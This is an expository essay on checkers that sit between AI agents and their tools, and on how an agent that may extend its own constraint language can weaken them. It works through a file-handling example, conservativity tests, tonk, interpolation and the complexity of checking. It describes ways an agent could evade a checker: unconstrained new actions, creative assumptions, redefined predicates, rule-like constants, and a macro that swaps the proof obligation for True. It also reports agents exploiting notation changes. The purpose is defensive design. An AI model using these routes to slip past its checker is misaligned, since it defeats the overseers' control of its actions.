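# When an AI system can extend the language its own constraints are written in

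## What does it mean for an AI system to extend the language of its own constraints?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that calls tools to do things such as read and send mail, delete files and make payments. Language models make mistakes, and text that an agent reads during a task can redirect it. Several researchers have therefore proposed putting a second, much smaller program between the agent and its tools. The agent submits an action with evidence that the action stays within agreed limits, and the smaller program checks the evidence and then runs or refuses the action. The agent is called the *proposer* and doesn't need to be trusted. The smaller program is called the *checker*, and it belongs to the *trusted base*, which is everything that must work correctly for the limits to be enforced: the checker, the statement of the limits, and whatever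 stops the agent from using its tools without going through the checker.

A program can check limits only if they are stated precisely, so people write them in a formal language, the *constraint language*. Its *vocabulary* (logicians call it the signature) consists of the types, predicates, constants and action names that its sentences may contain. Most designs fix the vocabulary before the agent starts work. But a long-running agent will come across tools and kinds of data that nobody listed, and it is convenient to let the agent add words for them. An *extension* is a change that adds vocabulary, with or without new assumptions about it. Once the agent may request extensions, it helps write the language of its own constraints, and a guarantee established for the old language may not hold for the new one.

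### From proof-carrying code to AI agents

The arrangement comes from 1990s operating systems research on how to run untrusted machine code at full speed without risking the whole machine. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) described an operating system that first publishes a safety policy, then accepts programs that come with a proof that they obey it. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) set out the general method.

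The consumer, the party that will run the code, publishes the policy. It consists of safety rules, which list the permitted operations and when each is safe, and an interface, which specifies what holds when the consumer calls the foreign code and what the code must make true before it returns. A mechanical procedure combines the policy with a particular program into one logical formula, the verification condition. For the policy in the paper's main example, Necula proves that a program whose formula is provable will read only memory that the policy allows. The producer of the code computes the formula, finds a proof by any method, and ships the proof with the program. The consumer recomputes the formula, checks that the proof proves it, and then runs the program without further tests. Tampering with the program or the proof usually makes the check fail, and if the check still passes, the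 resulting program is also safe.

This is worthwhile because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A naive version of Necula's checker fits in a couple of pages of code. The approach was tried on packet filters, which are small programs that pick out network traffic. Filters hand-written in machine code with proofs attached ran ten times faster than equivalent filters written in the interpreted language of the BSD Packet Filter, a popular tool at the time.

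Erik Meijer's *Guardians of the Agents* (ACM Queue, 2025) applied the idea to AI agents. If a user asks an agent to summarise an inbox, one of the messages might contain an instruction to forward everything to a stranger. This is a prompt injection, which is text in the data that the model treats as a command. In Meijer's approach, the model writes its whole plan before any tool runs, as a structured workflow over a predefined set of tools. A verifier then checks the plan against a policy, for instance that nothing the mail-fetching tool returns may flow into the body of a message to an outside address. The plan runs only if it passes. Meijer calls this "generate, verify, then execute". In the article's worked examples, existing analysis tools do most of the verifying. Meijer's 2026 talk *I've never seen anything scarier than an LLM with tool calls* is closer to Necula's approach, with agents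 that submit machine-checkable safety proofs along with their plans.

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, require the agent to attach a proof to each individual tool call. A program called the Airlock uses the contract, models of what each tool can do, and what the agent can see at that moment to work out the statement the agent must prove. It runs the call only if the proof establishes that statement. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's constraints then hold throughout execution for any agent, even a hostile one, as long as the trusted base behaves as they assume.

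In each of these designs, someone other than the agent chooses the vocabulary. Meijer takes the tools as given, and a contract as Ciliberto and colleagues define it lists them at signing. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026), another descendant of Necula's scheme, confines the agent to a finite set of well-formed actions. ARIA, the British government's research funding agency, is however paying for formal languages for writing safety specifications and proof certificates, and the description of ARIA's *funded projects* lists their users as teams of humans "and, later, AI systems". A system that writes specifications will probably have reason to add new terms.

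### An agent that handles secret files

A small example is enough to show what can happen. An agent looks after a company's files. Its constraint language has two types, File and Host (a host is a computer that a file can go to), two predicates, Secret and Approved, and one action, Send. There is one rule, that a secret file may go only to an approved host:

∀f ∀h: Send(f, h) ∧ Secret(f) → Approved(h)

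The company has also recorded two facts, Secret(payroll) and Approved(vault). It has recorded nothing about a file called draft or a host called mirror.

For the checker to allow Send(f, h), the agent must prove that if f is secret then h is approved. Sending payroll to vault takes a one-line proof, since Approved(vault) is on record. No proof exists for sending payroll to mirror, so the checker rejects it. The checker also rejects sending draft to mirror because, although draft may well be harmless, nothing on record shows this.

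Now the agent asks for four changes.

The system proposes Cleared(f, h) as an abbreviation for "if f is secret then h is approved", a condition it has to prove repeatedly. This is a *definitional extension*, because anyone can replace the new word with the old expression. The only risk is that a human reader will misunderstand it, because "cleared" sounds as though somebody had reviewed the transfer.

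The system has acquired a tool that puts a file on a public web page, and asks for a new action, Publish(f). The rule covers only Send, so the system could use Publish to make payroll public without breaking it. How much this weakens the rule's coverage depends on what the checker does with an action that no rule mentions. Under *default deny*, the checker refuses any action that no rule permits, so Publish stays useless until someone writes a rule permitting it.

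Next the agent asks the company to assume ¬Secret(draft), arguing that drafts never contain anything sensitive. This adds no new word to the language, but it puts the checker's refusals at risk. The checker had been refusing to send draft to mirror only because it lacked a proof, and the assumption supplies one.

Finally, Approved(h) has meant that the security team put h on a list, and the checker uses that list to determine which hosts are approved. The agent suggests that Approved should mean "has a valid encryption certificate", and that the checker should check for a certificate instead. The wording of the rule and the stored proofs stays the same, but payroll may now go to mirror if mirror has a certificate. The change risks altering the meaning of every sentence that contains Approved.

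Ciliberto and colleagues run into a version of that last case in ordinary travel booking. An entry in a register of bookings can mean that the hotel once issued a confirmation, or that the hotel is still holding the room. If the hotel stops holding the room, the entry remains true on the first reading but becomes false on the second, even though nobody has changed the register. They therefore require anyone who adds a field to the system's state to specify what fact about the world the field records, and to check that all the existing tools keep that record accurate.

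### Standish's three kinds of extension

Programmers encountered the same variety of changes decades ago, when user-extensible languages were popular. In 1975 the computer scientist Thomas Standish sorted these changes into three classes. *Paraphrase* adds a feature by defining it from features the language already has, as a macro does. *Orthophrase* adds something that the existing features cannot express, such as input and output in a language that has none. *Metaphrase* changes the rules of interpretation, so that existing expressions take on new meanings. Standish was already pessimistic about how well metaphrase had worked in practice.

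Cleared is a paraphrase, and the new reading of Approved is a metaphrase. Publish, as described, is an orthophrase. But if the company's web server counted as a host, the agent could have defined Publish(f) as Send(f, webserver). Publish would then be a paraphrase, and the old rule would apply to it, because every use of Publish could be replaced by a use of Send. So the class of a new action depends not on its name but on whether it comes with a definition and whether the tool behind it does what the definition implies.

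The assumption about draft fits less well, because Standish was classifying features of programming languages, which do not have assumptions in the logician's sense. It is closest to orthophrase, because it adds something that nobody could derive from what was already there. (If it were derivable, the agent could have proved it and would not have needed to request it.) It is also somewhat like metaphrase, since each new assumption about Secret narrows what the word can mean.

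The classification is still in use. O'Connor (2026) cites it to explain the design of *CBCL*, a language for messages between agents that lets the agents add message types while they run. CBCL allows paraphrase and deliberately excludes the other two.

### Three things a guarantee can mean

When people say that a constraint "still holds" after a change like these, they may have any of three things in mind.

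They may mean that the rules stay consistent, so that nobody can derive a contradiction from them. If the agent had asked for the broader assumption that no file is secret, adding it would have contradicted Secret(payroll), which is already on the record. In ordinary logic a contradiction proves everything, including Approved(mirror), so the checker would never refuse again, even though it was still working as designed. Contradictions between policy rules are seldom this easy to spot. In *Models for Security Policies in Proof-Carrying Code*, Appel and Felten (2001) treat the consistency of a policy as a separate problem from whether the host machine carries out its side of the policy.

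They may mean that old conclusions keep their force. In ordinary logic a new assumption never invalidates an old proof, so the checker will still accept everything it used to accept, but it may now also accept things it used to refuse. A conclusion keeps its force if it still means what it meant and if no sentence in the old vocabulary has become newly provable. Logicians call an extension that meets the second condition *conservative*. The assumption about draft is consistent but not conservative, because it makes a previously unprovable sentence about Secret provable.

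Or they may mean *coverage*, that the constraints still govern every action they were meant to govern. Adding Publish doesn't make the constraints inconsistent, and every proof and refusal about Send still stands. But the company wanted payroll data to stay off public machines, and the rule ensured this only while Send was the sole way for data to leave.

| Requested change | Standish's class | Rules stay consistent | Old conclusions keep their force | Rules still cover what the system does |
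|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared(f, h) as an abbreviation | paraphrase | yes | yes | yes |
| Publish(f) as a new action | orthophrase | yes | yes | no, without default deny or a new rule |
| Assume ¬Secret(draft) | nearest to orthophrase | yes | no | yes |
| Approved means "has a certificate" | metaphrase | yes, the text is unchanged | no | every Send, but by another standard |

A constraint can fail to capture part of what the user wants even before anyone extends the language it is written in. In one of Meijer's cases, the user wants to delete two text files, and the formal condition is that neither file exists afterwards. A plan that deletes every text file also meets this condition. Meijer fixes this by adding a clause that files outside the request stay unchanged.

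*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) tests a checker, built on the proof assistant Lean, that screens actions proposed by a language model in a sandboxed file system. The checker blocked 67% of the unsafe actions injected in the experiment, short of the 95% target but above the 28% blocked by a simple list of forbidden patterns. It blocked no legitimate requests. Koomullil attributes the misses to predicates that did not describe some of the dangerous actions, not to faults in the proofs. This was one small benchmark with a fixed vocabulary, and coverage would probably be no easier to maintain if the list of actions could grow.

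### New words, new rules, new checkers

A request to add vocabulary can be hard to tell apart from a more serious request to add rules. In Necula's system the two look almost the same. Necula wrote the logic in the Edinburgh Logical Framework, a general notation for logics, where a signature is a list of declared constants. Some constants are vocabulary, such as the predicate for "this value has this type". Others are rules of proof. For example, the rule for "and" is a constant that takes a proof of p and a proof of r and returns a proof of "p and r". The checker treats them all as entries in one list, so it can serve a different logic "just by changing the signature", and the same program handled both of Necula's trials.

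For the file agent, one new entry might declare Publish as an action that takes a File. Another might declare a constant, free, of type "proof of Approved(mirror)". Both entries have the same grammar, and neither changes the checker, but the first adds a word while the second adds a rule that lets the agent send payroll to mirror straight away. An unchanged checker is therefore weak evidence that a guarantee still holds, and anyone who lets an agent add entries has to look at what kind of entry each one is. People are not always careful about this even when they write the entries themselves. Necula admits to picking the rules for arithmetic "a bit haphazardly" and adding more as needed.

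One remedy in Koomullil's design is to audit the axioms behind each proof. In Lean, only a small core program, the *kernel*, determines what counts as proved, and Lean can list every axiom a proof uses. Koomullil's design accepts a certificate only if the kernel passes it and the list contains nothing beyond three standard axioms and assumptions the designers declared by name. This audit would reveal an entry like free, but not a new action like Publish, which needs no axiom, or a new reading of Approved.

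Changing the checker is a different kind of request, because everything else relies on its verdict. A replacement might accept the same proofs faster, or it might accept any proof, valid or not. An agent can also get much of the effect of a checker that accepts anything by changing the input to the existing one. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a macro that replaces the written obligation with the trivial statement True. The checker then passes a correct proof of True, which establishes nothing about the action. They report that AI agents have already exploited changes of notation like this in a system for submitting Lean proofs. To prevent this, their Airlock builds the statement directly in the kernel's language, using definitions the parties fixed beforehand, so that no notation from the agent can affect its meaning.

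Necula considered letting untrusted users write their own safety policies. A user would have to submit each new policy with an easily checked proof of some theorem about it, for example that all code obeying the new typing rules also uses memory safely. The obstacle in 1997 was that no known decidable test could confirm that a signature amounted to a proof of such a theorem.

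## Which additions to a language leave every old guarantee intact?

Necula wanted a mechanical test of whether a safety policy from an untrusted user was safe to adopt, but did not have one. Logicians had long before studied a smaller version of the problem, asking when someone can add a new word to an exact language without also adding a new claim. For definitions, their answer was two tests. One works for every kind of addition, and it provides most of what logic can offer the designer of an extensible constraint language.

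### Eliminability and non-creativity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) describes two requirements for a definition. *Eliminability* requires that every formula containing the new word be provably equivalent to some formula without it. *Non-creativity*, also called conservativeness, requires that any sentence in the old language that can be proved with the definition can also be proved without it.

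The file agent's abbreviation passes both. Its definition is

∀f ∀h: Cleared(f, h) ↔ (Secret(f) → Approved(h))

Cleared is eliminable because anyone can replace it with the right-hand side of its definition. For instance, Cleared(payroll, mirror) becomes Secret(payroll) → Approved(mirror). The same replacement shows that the definition is non-creative. When it is made on every line of a proof that uses Cleared, the definition becomes a statement of the form "A if and only if A", which is a truth of logic, and the other steps remain valid. If the last line did not contain Cleared, it hasn't changed, so the result is a proof, in the old language, of the same sentence.

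A definition of a predicate always passes if it has this shape and its right-hand side contains neither the new word nor any variable missing from the left. The condition on variables looks like pedantry, but an agent could do a lot of damage without it. Suppose the agent defines Movable(f) as Secret(f) → Approved(h), without saying which host h is. As a general statement the definition is

∀f ∀h: Movable(f) ↔ (Secret(f) → Approved(h))

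When f is payroll and h is vault, the right-hand side is true because vault is approved, so Movable(payroll) follows. When h is mirror instead, Movable(payroll) and Secret(payroll) together imply that mirror is approved, so payroll can go there.

Defining a name also requires a proof that exactly one thing fits the description. Without that proof, an agent that defines spare as "the approved host other than vault" can derive that such a host exists, even though the company never recorded that.

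The other requests come out differently. The assumption ¬Secret(draft) fails non-creativity immediately, since it is an old sentence that had no proof before. The action Publish(f), added with no assumptions about it, is non-creative but not eliminable. A method that Alessandro Padoa published in 1900 shows this: describe two situations that agree on everything the old vocabulary can express and differ on the new word. Payroll may or may not be on a public web page while all the facts about Secret, Approved and Send stay the same, so no expression built from those words can be equivalent to Publish(payroll). (A truth predicate for arithmetic, introduced by one equivalence per sentence, is also non-creative without being eliminable.)

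We can hardly require new words in an extensible language to be eliminable, because an agent with a truly new tool needs a word that the old ones can't replace. New words should still have to pass the test of non-creativity.

### Two forms of conservativity

An extension that passes the non-creativity test is a conservative extension. *Conservative Extensions in Guarded and Two-Variable Fragments* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2017) gives both forms of the definition. Let T be the old theory, the rules and facts on record, and T⁺ be T plus the new words and any assumptions about them.

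- T⁺ is *deductively conservative* over T if every sentence in the old vocabulary that follows from T⁺ already follows from T.
- T⁺ is *model-conservative* over T if every model of T can be turned into a model of T⁺ just by giving the new words a meaning.

A model here is a possible situation in which everything in the theory is true. It is specified completely, including which files and hosts exist and which files are secret. Model conservativity is about which of these situations remain possible, while deductive conservativity is about what people can prove.

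Model conservativity implies deductive conservativity. Suppose an old sentence A does not follow from T. Then A is false in some model of T. By model conservativity, we can give the new words meanings in that model that make it a model of T⁺. A contains none of the new words, so it is still false there. Hence A does not follow from T⁺ either.

The step "so A is still false there" seems too obvious to mention, but it depends on how the language works. Joseph Goguen and Rod Burstall made it part of their definition of a logical system. Computer scientists kept inventing new logics for specifying programs, and Goguen and Burstall, in *Institutions*, published in 1992, looked for what all of them must have in common. An institution, their term for a logical system, consists of a collection of vocabularies, the sentences and the models that belong to each vocabulary, and a relation that settles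 which sentences are true in which models. These parts must obey the *satisfaction condition*. Let M⁺ be a model for an enlarged vocabulary, let M be the same model cut back to the old vocabulary, and let A be an old sentence. Then

A is true in M⁺ if and only if A is true in M.

(The general condition also allows renaming, in which case A must first be translated.) In the file example, M⁺ might be a situation in which the agent has published payroll and sent nothing. Cutting M⁺ back removes the information about Publish and leaves the rest. The rule about Send is true in both M⁺ and the cut-back version.

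First-order logic, the ordinary logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some", meets the satisfaction condition, but one can design a constraint language that doesn't. Suppose the language had a sentence meaning "no action other than Send has touched payroll", where "action" covers whatever action names the language currently has. That sentence is true in the cut-back situation but false in the enlarged one, where the agent has published payroll. People who write security policies find sentences like this attractive, but the argument above fails in a language that contains them.

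A related problem arises in logics that treat missing information as negative information. Jung and Knorr (2025), in *Interpolation in Knowledge Representation*, point out that adding to a knowledge base in logic programming can invalidate earlier inferences. If the file agent's checker treated a file as harmless unless it was recorded as secret, adding a fact could overturn a permission that the checker had correctly granted. The rest of this section assumes an ordinary logic, in which old proofs stay valid when facts are added.

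### Why the converse fails

A deductively conservative extension need not be model-conservative. *Conservative Extensions in Expressive Description Logics* (Lutz, Walther and Wolter, 2007) gives an example that also applies to files and hosts. Description logics are restricted languages, mostly fragments of first-order logic, used to write *ontologies*, formal accounts of the terms of a field such as medicine. The basic description logic, ALC, describes classes of things using "and", "or", "not", and phrases such as "has some backup host that is encrypted" or "has only backup hosts that are encrypted".

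Suppose the old ontology requires every file to have a backup host and a copy host. An agent adds the class Onsite and requires every file to have a backup host that is onsite and a copy host that is not. A company with one file and one host, which serves as both backup and copy, is a model of the old ontology. But no meaning for Onsite will satisfy the new requirement there, because the same machine would have to be onsite and not onsite. So the extension is not model-conservative. It is still deductively conservative, because ALC cannot express that a file's backup host and copy host are the same machine, and anything ALC can describe could also happen in a company where they are different machines.

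First-order logic can express sameness, so this particular extension is not conservative there in either form. But the two forms still differ for other extensions. For example, we can add to ordinary arithmetic a name c and the infinitely many assumptions c > 0, c > 1, c > 2, and so on. A proof can use only finitely many of these assumptions, so some large enough number can stand in for c throughout the proof, and nothing new about arithmetic follows. Yet no ordinary natural number is larger than all the others, so c cannot name anything in that model.

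The difference matters if new facts keep arriving after the extension, as they would for an agent in daily use. Lutz and colleagues note that after a model-conservative extension, queries in the old vocabulary get the same answers as before, whatever data anyone adds in that vocabulary. They also note that deductive conservativity does not ensure this in description logics. Deductive conservativity is enough in first-order logic because, if F is a new fact in the old vocabulary, A follows from T plus F exactly when "if F then A" follows from T, and that conditional is itself a sentence in the old vocabulary. ALC has no such conditional linking a fact about one file to a conclusion about another, because its general statements relate classes to each other.

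### Tonk and Belnap's reply

The additions so far have been words for files, hosts and actions. An agent might also ask for new logical vocabulary, such as another connective alongside "and" and "or", and explain it by giving its rules of inference. Many philosophers of logic think the meaning of "and" consists entirely of such rules: from the two premises p and q, infer "p and q", and from "p and q", infer either half.

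In 1960 Arthur Prior made trouble for this idea with a connective called *tonk*. It has two rules:

- from p, infer p tonk q
- from p tonk q, infer q

"Or" obeys tonk's introduction rule, and "and" obeys its elimination rule, but together the two rules let the agent derive any sentence from any truth. For example, Approved(vault) is on record, so the agent infers "Approved(vault) tonk Approved(mirror)", and from that it infers Approved(mirror). In a system like Necula's, tonk and its two rules would be three ordinary entries in the signature, and the checker would process them correctly.

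In a 1962 reply that Restall (2007) quotes at length in *proof theory and meaning*, Nuel Belnap argued that the rules for a new connective have to fit an "antecedently given context of deducibility", the body of already accepted views about what follows from what. The rules fit if the extension is conservative, meaning that every newly derivable inference involves the new connective. Tonk fails because it lets us derive q from p, though neither contains tonk.

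Belnap also considered requiring that a connective's rules define it uniquely. Suppose the only rule for *plonk* is that "A plonk B" follows from B. The rule is conservative and therefore harmless, but it doesn't determine which connective plonk is, because "A or B" and "if A then B" both obey it. Uniqueness plays roughly the same role for connectives as eliminability does for ordinary words, and Belnap thought it less essential than conservativity.

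Critics have attacked the reply on several grounds. J. T. Stevenson argued instead that tonk fails because it has no possible truth table. When p is true and q is false, the introduction rule makes "p tonk q" true and the elimination rule makes it false. On the most direct reading, Restall worries that this diagnosis abandons the idea that rules give connectives their meaning, since truth tables would do so instead. Fox (2010), in *Quine's Master Argument*, argues that one of Quine's arguments generalises Prior's and defeats some of the replies to Prior.

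Restall's own examples show how much the verdict depends on the background logic. Suppose a very strict logic allows only one proof of q without connectives, the one whose sole premise is q. Adding the usual rules for "and" lets one infer "p and q" from p and q, and then q from "p and q". This is a new proof of q, with p as a second premise, so "and" fails the test. Weakening the background logic can also make tonk harmless. The derivation of Approved(mirror) joins two inferences end to end. The cut rule permits such joining, and a logic can restrict it. *The Meaning of Tonk* reports growing interest in logics of this kind, in which tonk need not allow such derivations.

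Another objection is that conservativity is too strict. According to Hume's Principle, the number of Fs equals the number of Gs exactly when the Fs and the Gs can be paired off one to one. Some philosophers of mathematics want to treat this as a definition of "the number of", because all of arithmetic follows from it in second-order logic. But it also implies, for every n, that there are at least n objects, so it is not conservative.

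The complaint about background dependence doesn't matter for constraint languages. A company that deploys an agent has already chosen a logic and wants its refusals in that logic to remain in force, so it needs a test relative to the existing language. The complaint about strictness is stronger, because companies do want some non-conservative additions, such as Approved(newhost) after buying a server. But such an addition creates a new permission, so someone with the authority to grant that permission should decide whether to add it.

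### How extensions combine

A long-running agent will ask for many extensions, and several agents may share one constraint language, so it would help if a reviewer could approve each request separately. This works in first-order logic as long as no two requests introduce the same new word.

The proof uses a theorem that William Craig published in 1957. Whenever B follows from A, there is a sentence, called an *interpolant*, that follows from A, implies B, and contains only vocabulary common to both. *Interpolation in First-Order Logic* (ten Cate and Comer, 2025) gives an example. Let A be "there is a cat, and every cat is big and green", and let B be "there is something big that is a cat or a dog". One interpolant is "there is a big cat", which omits "green" because it occurs only in A and "dog" because it occurs only in B.

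Let T be the old theory, and let E₁ and E₂ be two sets of additions with separate new vocabularies. The claim is that if T + E₁ and T + E₂ are each deductively conservative over T, then so is T + E₁ + E₂.

1. Let S be an old sentence that follows from T + E₁ + E₂. A proof of S uses finitely many assumptions. Let A be the conjunction of those from T + E₁, and B the conjunction of the remaining ones, which come from E₂.
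2. S follows from A and B together, so "if B then S" follows from A.
3. A contains no new words from E₂, and "if B then S" contains none from E₁. By Craig's theorem there is an interpolant I, written entirely in the old vocabulary.
4. I follows from A, hence from T + E₁. Since that extension is conservative, I follows from T alone.
5. "If B then S" follows from I, and B follows from E₂, so S follows from T + E₂. Since that extension is conservative as well, S follows from T.

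Jung and colleagues use the same technique to show that, in a logic with interpolation, a conservative extension stays conservative even if the test sentences contain words that appear in neither theory. No theorem is needed for model-conservative extensions, because in any model of T we can give meanings to the new words of E₁ and to those of E₂ without either choice interfering with the other.

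Both conditions in the theorem matter. George Boolos found a principle of the same general form as Hume's Principle that is consistent by itself but contradicts Hume's Principle. The two introduce different new terms, but Hume's Principle is not conservative, so the theorem does not apply.

The condition about separate vocabularies is easier to break by accident. Let P be a new predicate and c an existing name. One extension adds P(c), and another adds ¬P(c). Each is conservative on its own, because P is new and can be interpreted to make the added assumption true. Together they are contradictory, so every sentence becomes provable. For example, two copies of the file agent could each introduce a predicate Stale, with one recording Stale(draft) and the other ¬Stale(draft). Combining their records would make Approved(mirror) provable.

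Whether an addition is conservative depends on the language it is added to. Once the first copy's extension is in force, Stale is already part of the language, so adding ¬Stale(draft) is no longer conservative. A reviewer who tests each request against the current language will catch the clash, but will miss it if they test every request against the original language, perhaps because the copies work in parallel. Giving each copy its own prefix for new names would also prevent the clash.

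Whether the theorem holds also depends on the logic. Jung and Knorr observe that many formalisms used to represent knowledge lack interpolation in general. *Inseparability and Conservative Extensions of Description Logic Ontologies* (Botoeva, Konev and colleagues, 2018) discusses a closely related property, robustness under joins. In a logic with this property, if two ontologies share only the protected vocabulary, and the second implies nothing in that vocabulary that the first doesn't already imply, then joining them implies nothing new in that vocabulary either. ALC has this property, but it fails in ALCH, which adds statements that one relation is included in another, for example that whoever owns a file can read it. A designer who adds such statements to ALC can no longer rely on approving extensions one at a time.

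Interpolation also fails if only finite models count, as ten Cate and Comer report. The combination result still holds in that setting, which includes a company with finitely many files, but for a different reason. With a finite vocabulary, one first-order sentence can describe a finite model completely. If some finite model of T could not be expanded to interpret the new words as the addition requires, the sentence "the situation is not exactly this one" would be a new consequence in the old vocabulary. So the two forms of conservativity coincide over finite models, and the simple argument about models applies.

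### What checking costs

No program can decide in general whether a first-order extension is conservative, even when the extension adds no new words. Adding a sentence A from the old language to a theory T is conservative exactly when A already follows from T. A program that decided conservativity would therefore also decide whether A follows from T, and no program can do that for every A and T in first-order logic.

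Conservativity can be undecidable even in fragments of first-order logic where a program can decide whether a sentence is satisfiable. Jung and colleagues prove that it is undecidable in the two-variable fragment, in the guarded fragment, which limits how sentences may use "all" and "some", and in every fragment of first-order logic that contains either one. For the guarded fragment, they turn a simple computer into a pair of sentences. The first describes how the computer's run proceeds, and the second adds that either the run never ends or the record of it contains a mistake. If the computer halts, the first sentence allows a correct description of the halting run, but adding the second rules it out, so the extension is not conservative. A program that could decide conservativity could therefore decide whether such computers halt.

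Description logics do better. Ghilardi, Lutz and Wolter (2006), in *Did I Damage my Ontology?*, showed that for ALC the problem is decidable, and complete for double exponential time. In the worst case, then, the running time grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which for n = 10 is already a number of 309 digits. A closer analysis is more encouraging. If m is the size of the old ontology and n the size of the additions, their algorithm needs at most about

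2^(p(m) · 2^(p(n)))

steps, where p is a polynomial. The time is only singly exponential in the old ontology, which is also the worst-case cost of ordinary reasoning in ALC. The second exponential applies to the additions, which are usually small. Unfortunately the saving disappears if the user wants to protect only part of the old vocabulary, say Secret and Approved, and let the rest change.

When an extension is not conservative, the algorithm can produce a *witness*, a description of something that was possible before the change and is impossible after it. In one example, an ontology requires a certain kind of web service to have an integer and an array among its inputs. A developer then adds that it must also take a user ID, which is neither. The witness is a service of this kind whose inputs are all integers or arrays. A person can then decide whether the developer meant to rule it out.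 In the worst case, however, even the shortest witness is triple exponential in length, which is too long for a person to read.

Small increases in expressive power can make it much harder to check whether an addition leaves every old guarantee intact. Lutz and colleagues found that with counting and inverse relations ("is the backup host of"), the problem is no harder than it is for ALC, but that adding *nominals* as well, which are classes containing one named individual, makes it undecidable. This result covers OWL-DL, a standard language for ontologies on the web. *Separating Data Examples by Description Logic Concepts with Restricted Signatures* (2021) shows that even without counting or inverse relations, the problem takes a lot of computation when additions use just one nominal. In *Conservative Extensions in the Lightweight Description Logic EL*, Lutz and Wolter studied a much less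 expressive language, with little more than "and" and "some", in which ordinary reasoning is fast.

| Language | Time to decide deductive conservativity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| EL ("and" and "some" only) | exponential | Lutz and Wolter |
| ALC | double exponential | Ghilardi and colleagues |
| ALC with counting and inverse relations | double exponential | Lutz and colleagues |
| ALC, where the additions name one individual | at least triple exponential | *Separating Data Examples by Description Logic Concepts with Restricted Signatures* |
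| ALC with counting, inverse relations and nominals | undecidable | Lutz and colleagues |
| Two-variable or guarded fragment, full first-order logic | undecidable | Jung and colleagues |

The table is for the deductive form. Model conservativity, which gives the better guarantee, is undecidable already in ALC.

A finding that an extension is conservative also applies only to the language in which it was tested. Lutz and colleagues describe adding to a university ontology the statement that every introductory lecture on theoretical computer science covers both automata theory and complexity theory, two different subjects. This is conservative with respect to the old terms for lectures only if the language can't express how many subjects a lecture has, because the addition rules out such a lecture with only one subject. Anyone who later adds counting to a constraint language would have to recheck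 the extensions already accepted.

### Cheaper tests

In practice people settle for fast tests that err toward rejecting additions. Ontologies can be very large (SNOMED CT, a widely used medical one, has more than 300,000 class names), but many consist mainly of non-circular definitions. Each new definition of this kind is conservative because of its form alone. For acyclic ontologies in EL, Botoeva and colleagues describe algorithms that compare two versions in polynomial time. Konev, Ludwig and Wolter's *Logical Difference Computation with CEX2.5* presents a tool that lists the logical differences between such versions, which they ran on successive releases of the US National Cancer Institute's ontology.

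Another family of tests relies on *locality*. The checker treats every new class as empty and tests whether the new assumptions become trivially true. If they do, the extension is model-conservative, because any model of the old assumptions also satisfies the new ones once the new classes are empty. For example, suppose the file agent introduces the class Archived and the assumption that every archived file is secret. The assumption holds automatically when there are no archived files, so the request passes. The assumption ¬Secret(draft) contains no new class to treat as empty, so it correctly fails. The definition of Cleared is conservative but also fails, because an empty Cleared would not match the definition's right-hand side, so a checker would need a separate rule for definitions.

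*Algebraic Data Integration* (2015) takes a similar approach for equational logic, where conservativity is again undecidable. Its algorithm uses the new equations to eliminate new symbols by substitution. If every remaining equation is trivial or provable in the old theory, the extension is conservative. In one of the paper's examples, a non-conservative extension reduces to 0 = 1. The paper also gives an example of a conservative extension that fails the test.

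All these tests require a way to express the new words in old terms, and the agent could find it instead of the checker, as in proof-carrying code. For each new predicate, the agent would supply an expression in the old vocabulary. It would also prove that the new assumptions follow from the old theory once these expressions are substituted for the predicates. The checker would only have to check the proofs. If they are correct, the same substitution turns any proof that uses the new predicates into one that doesn't, so the extension is conservative. Cleared passes with its own right-hand side as the expression, and Archived passes with an expression that is never true. Proof assistants build related requirements into their rules for definitions.

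Some harmless requests would still fail. The agent might want a predicate Before(f, g) that puts all files in some arbitrary order. Any collection of files can be ordered, so adding the predicate is conservative. But no expression in the old vocabulary distinguishes between two ordinary files about which nothing is on record, so none can put one of them first.

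## How can a constraint keep its wording and stop covering new actions?

The tests for conservativity reject some harmless requests, such as Before, but all of them accept Publish. Publish(f) is a conservative extension when added with no assumptions, and the agent can then use it to put payroll on a public web page. The tests are working correctly, because they check only for new conclusions in the old vocabulary, which cannot express "payroll is on a public page". Publish is also model-conservative, because in any situation that the old rules allow, we can give Publish any meaning, including one on which the agent has published payroll. The request passes because it comes with no assumptions about Publish, and without such assumptions no rule restricts the action.

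The file agent's checker allows an action only if there is a proof that the action meets the rules' requirements. The rules have no requirements for Publish(payroll), so there is nothing to prove. A checker of this kind allows any action the rules don't cover, unless its designer adds a separate test to block such actions.

### New files and hosts

An agent can also undermine a guarantee by adding things for the old words to apply to, without adding a word to the language. Model theory has an exact result about this. If some files and hosts are deleted from a situation and all the facts about the rest stay the same, what remains is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *First-order Model Theory* calls a *substructure*. A *universal* sentence, like the rule about Send, is some "for all" quantifiers followed by a condition without quantifiers. If a universal sentence is true, it stays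 true after any deletion, because a counterexample among the remaining objects would have been a counterexample before.

The *Łoś–Tarski theorem* adds the converse: any first-order sentence that survives every deletion is equivalent to a universal one. The proof goes roughly as follows. Let S survive every deletion, let U be the set of universal sentences that follow from S, and let M be any situation in which all of U is true. Suppose no situation containing M made S true. Then finitely many basic facts about M would already contradict S. In that case "no objects are related in this way" would be a universal sentence that follows from S, so it would belong to U, although it is false in M. So some situation containing M does make S true, and S survives the deletion that leads back to M. Hence S follows from U, and in fact from finitely many sentences in U, which combine into one. (If only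 finite situations count, the converse fails, but universal sentences still survive deletion.)

"Every secret file has a backup on an approved host" is not universal, because it contains "there is a host", and deleting vault can make it false. The vocabulary matters here too. Suppose the language has a function, backup(f), that names the backup host of each file. Then we can't delete a host without also deleting the files it backs up, and the rule becomes

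∀f: Secret(f) → Approved(backup(f))

which is universal and survives.

When an agent keeps acquiring things, an earlier audit can go out of date. Suppose an auditor checks every file and host in the company and confirms that no secret file has gone to an unapproved host. The agent then registers a new, unapproved host called spare, and somebody copies the secret file payroll to it by hand. The sentence the auditor confirmed is now false, although every fact the auditor checked is unchanged. The rule still applies to spare, so a checker that tests each transfer as it comes up will block any attempt to send payroll there. Sentences of the form "there is an approved host" stay true as hosts are added, but they forbid nothing, and most constraints are there to forbid something.

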